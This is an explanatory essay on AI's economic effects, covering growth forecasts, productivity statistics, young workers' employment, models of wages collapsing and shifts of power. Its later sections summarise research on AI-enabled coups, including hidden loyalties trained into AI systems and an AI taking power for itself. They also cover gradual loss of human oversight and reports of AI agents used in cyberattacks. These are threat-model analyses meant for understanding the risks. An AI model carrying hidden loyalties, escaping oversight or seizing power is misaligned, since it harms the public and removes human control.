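If $1 million of chips and robots produces $1 million of output a year, owners reinvest half of that output, and a fifth of the equipment wears out each year, the economy grows by 30% a year. If the equipment produces half as much, growth falls to 5%. So even with full automation, explosive growth depends on how productive the equipment is. In the GATE model, growth can be well above 10% a year, but the model leaves out most of the legal and organisational delays that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

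Other estimates fall between these two. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projected in 2025 that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over a decade, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, according to Stanford HAI. The United States and Britain would gain more because finance and information technology make up more of their economies. Much of the range for each country depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, also cited by Stanford HAI, 6,000 executives in four countries expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over three years.

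| Estimate | Effect | Main assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | About 0.07 points a year for ten years | Few tasks are profitable to automate |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.2 to 1.3 points a year for ten years | Speed of adoption and mix of industries |
| Survey of executives, 2026 | About 0.5 points a year for three years | Managers' expectations for their own firms |
| GATE, 2025 | Growth can exceed 10% a year | AI can eventually do every task, and investment follows |

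The first three describe the next few years of adoption, and GATE describes what could follow if automation continues. In the bottleneck example, they would correspond to different rows of the table. An executive's forecast for the next three years may therefore be correct and still offer very little guidance about the following ten.

### What the productivity statistics show

Studies of individual jobs have mostly found sizeable gains. Stanford HAI's review includes increases of 14% to 15% in the number of problems customer support agents solved per hour, 26% in the code changes software developers completed, and 50% in the output of marketing teams. METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI. METR could not replicate this result later, partly because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and it thought AI was probably speeding developers up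 by the end of 2025.

Such gains have a smaller effect on the economy as a whole. If software developers produced 2% of a country's output, a 26% improvement in their work would raise total output by only about 0.5%. The true effect would probably be smaller, since completing 26% more code changes doesn't necessarily mean producing 26% more useful software.

The evidence from whole firms is mixed. Aldasoro and colleagues studied 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024 and found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, and by more in firms that also spent on training. But the executives in Yotzov's survey reported widespread adoption with very little effect on productivity so far. In November 2026 the AI100 panel concluded that AI was not yet covering its costs, which is closer to what the executives reported.

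US labour productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of 1.4% over the previous decade. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks this may be the start of the upward part of a "J-curve". When a firm adopts a new technology, employees spend time redesigning their work and learning new skills. Statisticians count their hours but not the value of what they have learned, so productivity at first looks worse than it is. The gains appear later, when the firm benefits from the new way of working.

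This explanation is plausible, but it is too early to credit AI with the whole increase. Productivity often swings from year to year for other reasons. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimates, based on how much time workers say they save, that AI has raised labour productivity by 1.1% to 1.3%. That gain built up over about three years, so it cannot account for all of the extra 1.3 percentage points in 2025. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that AI currently adds only 0.01 points to total factor productivity growth.

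AI can also raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive. A new data centre counts as investment in the year a company builds it, even if customers never find a use for it. Imported chips do not add to GDP, because statisticians subtract imports. A rise in output during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI has improved the rest of the economy. Better evidence would be several years of faster productivity growth in the industries that use AI most, with the largest gains at firms that reorganised around it.

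### Benefits that GDP leaves out

GDP values what people buy at the price they pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it directly. If the chatbot replaces a paid translator, measured spending can fall while the user gets the same translation for free. The user gains consumer surplus, which is the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated this surplus by asking Americans how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI for a month. Stanford HAI reports that the average among users rose from $98 in 2025 to $125 in early 2026, while the number of users rose from 95 million to 115 million. Multiplying the average by the number of users and by twelve months gives an annual surplus of about $112 billion for 2025 and $172 billion for early 2026.

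However, the median user in 2026 would have given up AI for just $11.40 a month, so most of the total comes from a minority who value it very highly. People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it.

The surplus is several times the AI companies' revenue, but it is too small to mean that statisticians are overlooking a transformed economy. US GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so $172 billion is about 0.6% of it. If they counted the year's $60 billion increase, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to growth. They also leave out the surplus from older products, such as search engines and antibiotics, so including it for AI alone would exaggerate AI's importance.

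Prices are another source of error. To calculate real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index, which they usually build by tracking the price of the same product. Suppose one model costs $10 all year, and a competitor releases an equally good one for $1. The index for the old model shows no change, although customers can now buy the same quality for 90% less. Zhu found that this method misses more than four-fifths of the quality-adjusted fall in AI prices.

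The error distorts figures for particular industries more than it distorts GDP. When an insurer buys AI, statisticians count it as output of the AI company and subtract it as an input of the insurer. If they underestimate how much AI the insurer received, the AI company looks less productive than it is and the insurer looks more productive. These two mistakes largely cancel out in the national total. When households buy AI, statisticians don't subtract it as any firm's input, so the underestimate lowers measured GDP.

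## What happens to jobs and wages as more tasks are automated?

When AI lets an insurer settle the same number of claims with less work, the insurer can employ fewer claims handlers, cut its prices to win more customers, or give the handlers something else to do. Total US employment has kept growing so far. But firms have become slower to hire young people for the jobs most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of this slowdown AI has caused. In theory, wages could rise for decades as AI takes over more tasks and then fall within a few years, even if AI improves at a steady pace.

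### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a set of tasks. For example, an accountant who prepares tax returns collects documents, enters figures, looks for deductions and talks to the client. Software that enters the figures takes over one of these tasks, but it also makes each return cheaper, so the accountant may get more clients.

Suppose a tax return and a small custom program each take 10 hours of work, and AI takes over four of those hours at almost no cost. If competition forces firms to pass on the saving, both prices fall by 40%. What happens to employment then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price:

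hours worked afterwards ÷ hours worked before = (1 − a)^(1 − ε)

Here a is the share of the work that AI takes over, and ε is the elasticity. A household needs only one tax return a year, however cheap it is, so ε for tax returns might be 0.2. Many small businesses would order custom software if they could afford it, so ε for custom software might be 1.5.

| | Tax returns | Custom programs |
|---|---|---|
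| Hours of human work per order | 10, then 6 | 10, then 6 |
| Orders | 1,000, then 1,108 | 1,000, then 2,152 |
| Total hours of human work | 10,000, then 6,648 | 10,000, then 12,912 |
| Change in employment | −34% | +29% |

The same automation puts a third of the accountants out of work but creates jobs for programmers. Employment grows if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the extra orders replace the lost hours. But if firms don't lower their prices, they sell no more than before and need 40% fewer hours in both occupations. Demand also tends to become less elastic as customers get all they want, so an occupation can grow for years and then shrink while AI keeps improving steadily.

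The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that AI's effect on pay depends on how much expertise the automated tasks require (cited in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*). If AI does the easy parts of a job, fewer people are qualified for what remains, so the occupation may shrink while its wages rise. If AI does the expert parts, wages may fall because more people can do the job. Satellite navigation had the second effect on taxi driving, since drivers no longer had to memorise a city.

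### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these clients, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at any time, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how far language models could do or speed up each occupation's tasks.

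Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied grew by 6%.

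Nearly all of the divergence came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before. Base pay hardly diverged, although the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people delegate tasks to Claude or collaborate with it. Among young workers, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of exposure to delegation, while exposure to collaboration had no significant effect. Among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher where collaboration was common. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is involved. Even so, the researchers describe their results as early indicators, not estimates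 of what AI caused.

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched three public dashboards to track AI's economic effects, one of them based on the ADP data. The October update shows the decline among young workers deepening, with faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34. AI can do little of the work of home health aides, and among them employment is growing fastest for the youngest. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment has fallen by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% for young men. But young women's employment has also grown more slowly in the least exposed jobs, so the lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to the occupations they work in.

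Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compared industries within each state and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

New graduates have had trouble too. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating into Disruption*, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates whose college majors were most exposed to AI, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors. They measured a major's exposure by the occupations its graduates had typically entered, so it does not depend on who later adopted AI. For comparison, Americans who graduated into a large recession earned about 10% less in their first year, and most of that loss faded within seven years.

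### Studies that find little effect

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is the most detailed study of people who use AI. It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, teachers and customer support staff. It linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

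The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. Even workers who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity earned no more than before. Users' work did change. About 85% of users put the time they saved into other tasks, and at workplaces that promoted chatbots, 17% had taken on new ones, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, but they were too few to raise the average.

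Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline up to 2024. The comparison would miss any effect that reached both kinds of workplace. For example, a firm that has not adopted AI may still put off hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon, or it may lose customers to a competitor that has adopted it.

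The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for signs that AI is disrupting the US labour market as a whole. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI spread to workplaces. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived* reports that the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had stayed roughly steady, and that a growing share of unemployed people was not coming from those jobs. A year later, the lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

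Measures like these would detect mass displacement, but they could easily miss a hiring slump among young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the Stanford sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A 19% gap among those exposed young workers amounts to less than 1% of all jobs.

The newest figures on unemployment are also reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study the summer of 2026. They thought it might be the first summer when enough firms used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by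 nearly two percentage points, but this broader measure had not risen significantly either.

Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and the government raised its figures for the previous two months by 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). But white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, described in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The report puts white-collar employment 1.5 million below where it would be if its 2005–2019 trend had continued. That estimate assumes the earlier trend was sustainable, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

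### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Latest data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | Employment gap of 19% |
| Tucker | Young workers in more and less exposed industries | Mid-2025 | Employment down 12% in the most exposed |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users | December 2024 | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |
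| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates in summer 2026 and in earlier summers | August 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment |

Some of these results are compatible. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, so unemployment can stay flat while earnings and employment in occupations exposed to AI fall.

Another difference is that exposure ratings describe what AI could do, while the Danish survey asked who was using it. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs for people with degrees, so anything else that hurts those jobs will look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed shrank from 18% to 9%. It is hard to say which estimate is better, because pandemic disruption to schools and universities may have hurt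 graduates independently of AI, but AI may also threaten graduate jobs because it is good at what people learn from books.

Interest rates are the other main possible cause of the relative decline in young people's employment, because they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Millet (2026) raised this objection to the payroll study. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes Brynjolfsson's estimate, though the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of this decline.

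Hiring also goes through cycles, and new entrants suffer most when firms are neither hiring nor firing. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) treats a low hiring rate as a major cause of graduates' difficulties. In a companion article, the institute reports that a smaller share of young graduates work in jobs that don't need a degree than in 2017. Part of the fall in the payroll data looks like a correction of an earlier gain. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since dropped by 30. A return to normal would have ended in late 2022, when the early gain had disappeared, but the decline continued for another 17 points.

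The timing of the slump suggests more than one cause. Tucker finds that hiring fell as soon as ChatGPT appeared, when hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around it. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest set of controls, and other factors probably caused the earlier decline. Most plausibly, the slump began for other reasons and AI has added to it since about 2024. The Danish records end just as AI's contribution would have begun.

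The 19% also cannot be applied to the whole country, because ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the Census survey shows exposed occupations growing faster.

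Better data could settle some of this. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes US government surveys because they often ask firms only whether they use AI and do not link the answers to what happens to the firms' workers.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

Evidence from a few years of partial automation says little about what would happen if AI did most of the work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine this with a model in which the economy needs many different tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a share that grows over time. As long as labour is scarce, output and wages are:

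Y = A · [K^((σ−1)/σ) · Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) · (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) · (Y/L)^(1/σ) · (1−Φ)^(1/σ)

- Y is output, and w is the wage.
- K is the amount of capital, such as computers and robots, and L is the amount of labour.
- Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do.
- σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, the tasks depend on each other.
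- A is the general level of productivity.

In one of their examples there is ten times as much capital as labour, and the tasks depend on each other strongly (σ = 0.2). Setting A and L to 1 gives these results:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
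| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation at first helps workers because they can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Those tasks hold up everything else, so the people who do them are valuable. As fewer such tasks remain, more and more workers crowd into each one, until human work is no longer the bottleneck. Labour loses its scarcity completely when

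Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

which is 10/11, or about 91%, in this example. Beyond that point some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns no more than the unit of capital that could take their place.

If AI took over another two percentage points of all tasks every year, wages would rise for 41 years and then fall by 85% in less than five. Wages would have a threshold even though AI capability would not, since AI would improve no faster in year 41 than before. Measuring AI alone would not reveal where the threshold is, because it depends on the amount of capital per worker. With ten times as much capital as in the example, the wage at 90% automation would be 17.8 instead of 1.6.

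Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so enough work always remains for people and wages rise forever. In the second, machines can do everything after 20 years, and wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete. In the third, full automation takes only five years, and Korinek (2024) explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that the collapse starts in year three. In the fourth, a burst of automation leaves many difficult tasks untouched, and wages collapse but recover once investment has caught up and labour is scarce again.

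The model shows only that such a collapse is possible. Its dates are assumptions, taken in two cases from guesses by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It also assumes that workers can move at once to any remaining task. A claims handler cannot become a nurse in a month, so many people could lose income long before average wages peaked. But society might reserve some jobs for people even if machines could do them, as it may with judges and priests. Korinek and Suh find that enough work of this kind could keep wages growing.

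A more common reason for optimism is that earlier technologies created many new occupations. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine small, existing abilities. Writing prompts for an AI system, for instance, requires defining a goal, drafting, reading and judging the result. New jobs will therefore protect wages only if they include something that machines still cannot do, or that people prefer to get from other people.

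### Who gets the income

At the bottom of the table, wages are back where they started, but output is 11 times as high. If ten people in that economy own the capital equally, each has an income of 11. If one of them owns all of it, the other nine get 1 each and the owner gets 101. A fall in labour's share of income can therefore accompany general prosperity or extreme inequality, depending on who owns the machines and how governments tax them. Workers whose labour is worth little may also lose some influence over their governments.

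Inequality among workers could widen as well. In a version of the model where workers differ in skill, Korinek and Suh find that a shrinking fraction of superstars may earn ever more while automation devalues the work of most others. They also calculate that slowing automation could greatly benefit workers but would sacrifice a growing share of output. Taxing owners of capital and sharing the proceeds would avoid that loss, if voters and governments could agree on it.

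So far, employment trends in exposed occupations have differed by experience. In the payroll data, employment grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 but fell among the youngest. Experience seems to protect people less in occupations that few graduates enter, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues see exposed workers falling behind up to the age of 30.

### Learning a job when AI does the easy parts

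Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, found in textbooks and manuals, more easily than tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Junior employees also tend to get the routine work that is easiest to check, and AI has improved fastest at that kind of work.

Junior employees' routine work has traditionally paid for their training. A junior analyst might earn $60,000 and do routine work worth $50,000 to the firm, so training the analyst costs the firm $10,000 a year, which it recovers later if the analyst stays. If AI can do the same routine work for $5,000, the firm saves only $5,000 by having the analyst do it, and the cost of training rises to $55,000. Once the analyst is trained, a competitor could hire them without having paid any of that cost.

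Each firm would do better to hire people trained elsewhere, but if every firm does this, experienced staff will eventually become scarce. Hiring has moved slightly in this direction. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries where AI use is widespread, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. A shortage would take years to appear, and AI might learn to do the senior work first.

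AI could also make it easier to enter an occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard cite experiments in which chatbots helped the least experienced workers most. In Denmark, the chatbot users who changed occupation moved especially into IT support and office work, which do not require formal qualifications. AI seems to have given them some of the expertise they lacked.

### Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts

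In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2026 he had expected more displacement by then.

Employment totals and most of economic history support Huang's side. After earlier waves of automation, people found other work and real wages rose. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages also rise until they peak, so healthy figures today fit both a lasting boom and a later collapse. The historical argument depends on there being enough tasks that people still do better than machines.

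Amodei's forecast could still come true, but the evidence is far from confirming it. The decline is concentrated among young workers in certain occupations, some of it has other causes, and it has come mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. The forecast would have stronger support if dismissals rose, if workers in their forties saw a similar decline, or if pay fell in exposed occupations while the rest of the economy grew.

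Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. According to Irwin and Brown, he proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, partly because workers can demand better pay when employers compete for them. This could work well while automation is partial, since those services need people and many don't have enough. If AI could eventually do nearly everything, wages in these jobs would depend less on the work's market value and more on how much taxpayers were willing to pay for it.

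## Who gains and who loses power?

If wages came to depend on what taxpayers were willing to pay, workers would lose power as well as income. That power could pass to the companies that own AI, to governments, to anyone with a cheap model, or to AI systems themselves. Most of these shifts could happen without AGI, though some could speed up sharply at particular points.

### Capability and power

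In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment. They think Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two, because it lists proving theorems and writing novels together with ordering materials and directing experiments. Training can teach a model to prove theorems, but the model can order materials only if somebody gives it an account and a budget. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep AI as a supervised tool however capable it becomes.

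Competition may push people to hand over power to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that once AI makes better and faster decisions, firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose business to firms that don't, and that governments will face the same pressure from rival states. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that firms have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, as with self-driving cars, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons. They don't expect these incentives to change suddenly when AI reaches some level of capability.

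The incentive to have people check AI's decisions seems to weaken as AI improves. Suppose an insurer pays $20 to have a person check each decision on a claim, and a wrong decision costs it $5,000. If the AI is wrong once in 100 claims, unchecked errors would cost an average of $50 per claim, so checking saves money. If it is wrong once in 1,000 claims, they would cost only $5, and the insurer saves money by dropping the check. The break-even point is one error in 250 claims. If the insurer bears only a fifth of the damage and its customers bear the rest, the break-even point is one error in 50, so the insurer will stop checking sooner. Authority could therefore pass to AI one type of decision at a time, and liability law would affect how soon.

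War might also make leaders less cautious with AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that conflict makes leaders feel more threatened, and that this leads them to give AI more access and authority. The argument is strongest for fragile states in long conflicts, but both steps still need evidence.

Competition may also do some good by making AI systems more obedient. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful reasons to build better alignment tools, which make models behave as intended. But Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every system did what its operator asked.

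### Who controls the models and the computers

Training a leading model costs about the same however many people use it, which favours large developers. A company that spends $5 billion on a model and has 100 million paying users has to earn $50 from each to recover the cost. A rival that spends the same amount but has five million paying users would need $1,000 from each.

The rival could also wait for costs to fall. Based on figures from Genewein and colleagues, cheaper computing and better algorithms cut the cost of matching a given model by a factor of about 4.5 each year. A model that cost $5 billion to train would cost about $1.1 billion to match after one year and $250 million after two. High costs therefore concentrate control of the newest models, while older abilities spread. The leaders' power depends on how much a lead of a year or so is worth.

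Control of the largest data centres is concentrated too. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sites built for Anthropic and Amazon, for Microsoft, and for Meta have each held the record. The company that uses a data centre does not always own it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, so a competitor could raise Anthropic's rent or refuse to renew the lease.

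*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that five companies control the models people increasingly rely on, and that this concentration is nearly impossible to reverse once established. The high cost of training makes an oligopoly at the frontier plausible, but the claim that it would be permanent is weaker. For it to last, the leaders' advantages would have to grow faster than cheaper training erodes them, and the best open-weight models are still only months behind.

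Power can also concentrate within a company. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, as Fortune described that month in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else through a single share, which they hold through a company of their own.

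The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can do so without losing this control. It ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

This structure could help Anthropic delay a profitable but unsafe model when shareholders want a quick release. It also leaves shareholders with little recourse if the founders or trustees judge badly. The founders' control doesn't depend on AGI, but it becomes more important as Anthropic's models improve and more people rely on them. Governments can still limit this control, and the US government has already intervened in the release of some models.

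### When states and firms need fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues worry more about nearly everyone losing influence. People shape the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because firms and governments need them. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so firms need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them reasons to pay for schools and to avoid provoking a revolt.

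A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens. It can pay the elite and the army to stay loyal without taxing the population, and people who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies' profits.

A government could quickly lose much of its financial reason to keep workers productive, even if automation is gradual and no single AI system makes a leap. In Korinek and Suh's example, labour's share of income falls from 84% to 32% as automation rises from 82% to 88% of tasks, which would take three years at two percentage points a year. If a government taxes all income at the same rate, the share of its revenue that comes from wages falls just as far.

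Taxing AI profits and sharing the money would protect people's incomes, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would also make people depend on a state that no longer needs them. AI companies could also use their profits to influence the laws that govern them. People might be richer than ever, which would make their loss of influence hard to notice. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford necessities.

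The comparison with oil states is informative but imperfect. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, partly because it already had strong institutions and continued to tax its citizens. Many countries would likewise enter an AI economy with courts, elections and a free press. Those institutions would help most if governments protected them while still needing people's work.

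Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process. He expects people to notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it. US voters' opposition to AI data centres suggests he is right about the present.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that resistance would be enough, because economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce one another. A government with AI surveillance and automated police might also stop protests before they grew. A strike works only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers, so people have the most leverage while their work is still necessary. Jedlička's objection is therefore strong for the early stages of automation but weaker for the later ones.

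### AI-enabled coups

A small group could also use AI to seize power deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, think the likeliest people to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that established democracies would be at risk too. *AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators need other people, because soldiers have to fight for them and civil servants have to carry out their orders. AI could replace those people in three ways:

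- Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal to them alone, instead of to the law or an institution.
- Someone could train hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people trust and deploy.
- A few officials or executives could keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning or hacking.

A loyal AI workforce is dangerous partly because it consists of many copies of the same system. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 officers, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If 50 copies of one AI system all make the same decision, the chance is 10%. Real officers influence one another, so the true difference is smaller. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that failures are less likely to be correlated in systems that rely on humans,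 and the example supports this.

Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses top experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. A system could cross this demanding threshold without matching people at most other work. Each soldier or official whom AI replaces is one fewer person who could refuse to help seize power, so this check weakens gradually. Exclusive access to advanced AI depends more on a sudden gain, because a group can't keep an ability to itself for long if rivals are close behind.

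Current technology is still far from this scenario. Agents still need human help with much of their work, and robots struggle with housework. Anyone who wanted to take over a country today would need many human supporters to hold its streets and buildings.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties and to share their best models with several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so nobody can control every system by corrupting one supplier. These measures seem worthwhile even if a coup is unlikely, because they also protect against ordinary faults and sabotage. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a human coup attempt could make it easier for AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and would have few people to keep those systems in check.

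### Cheap models in many hands

Open-weight models spread power more widely. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or see what people do with it. Small firms, poor countries and criminals can therefore use it without a large company's permission.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that attackers combined "agentic offensive frameworks", which companies normally use to test their own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The effects of the attacks ranged from outages to compromised systems.

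At a conference earlier that month, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described one such attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the agent to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database.

The NCSC saw attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and it thinks good security practice could prevent nearly all such attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the AI tools gave attackers no new abilities, but worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run.

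Searching exhaustively makes a large difference, even without greater skill. Suppose a company has 200 systems connected to the internet, and each has a 0.5% chance of containing an unfixed flaw. A human attacker who has time to examine 20 of them has about a 10% chance of finding a flaw. An equally skilled AI agent that examines all 200 has a 63% chance. If the company runs the same kind of agent first and fixes nine in ten of the flaws, the attacking agent's chance falls to about 10%.

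Defenders are already using AI in this way. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of Linux, the software that runs most servers, fixed over a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Attacks by agents are also easy to detect for now, because they generate so much activity. But David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because AI systems that defend networks on their own are not yet reliable. An organisation with few security staff may also take months to install a fix that a software company wrote in a day.

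These attacks didn't require AGI or even the best models; CrowdStrike has seen attackers succeed with older ones. But new abilities may appear suddenly before they spread. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. If open models catch up within months, as they have in other areas, defenders have that long to prepare.

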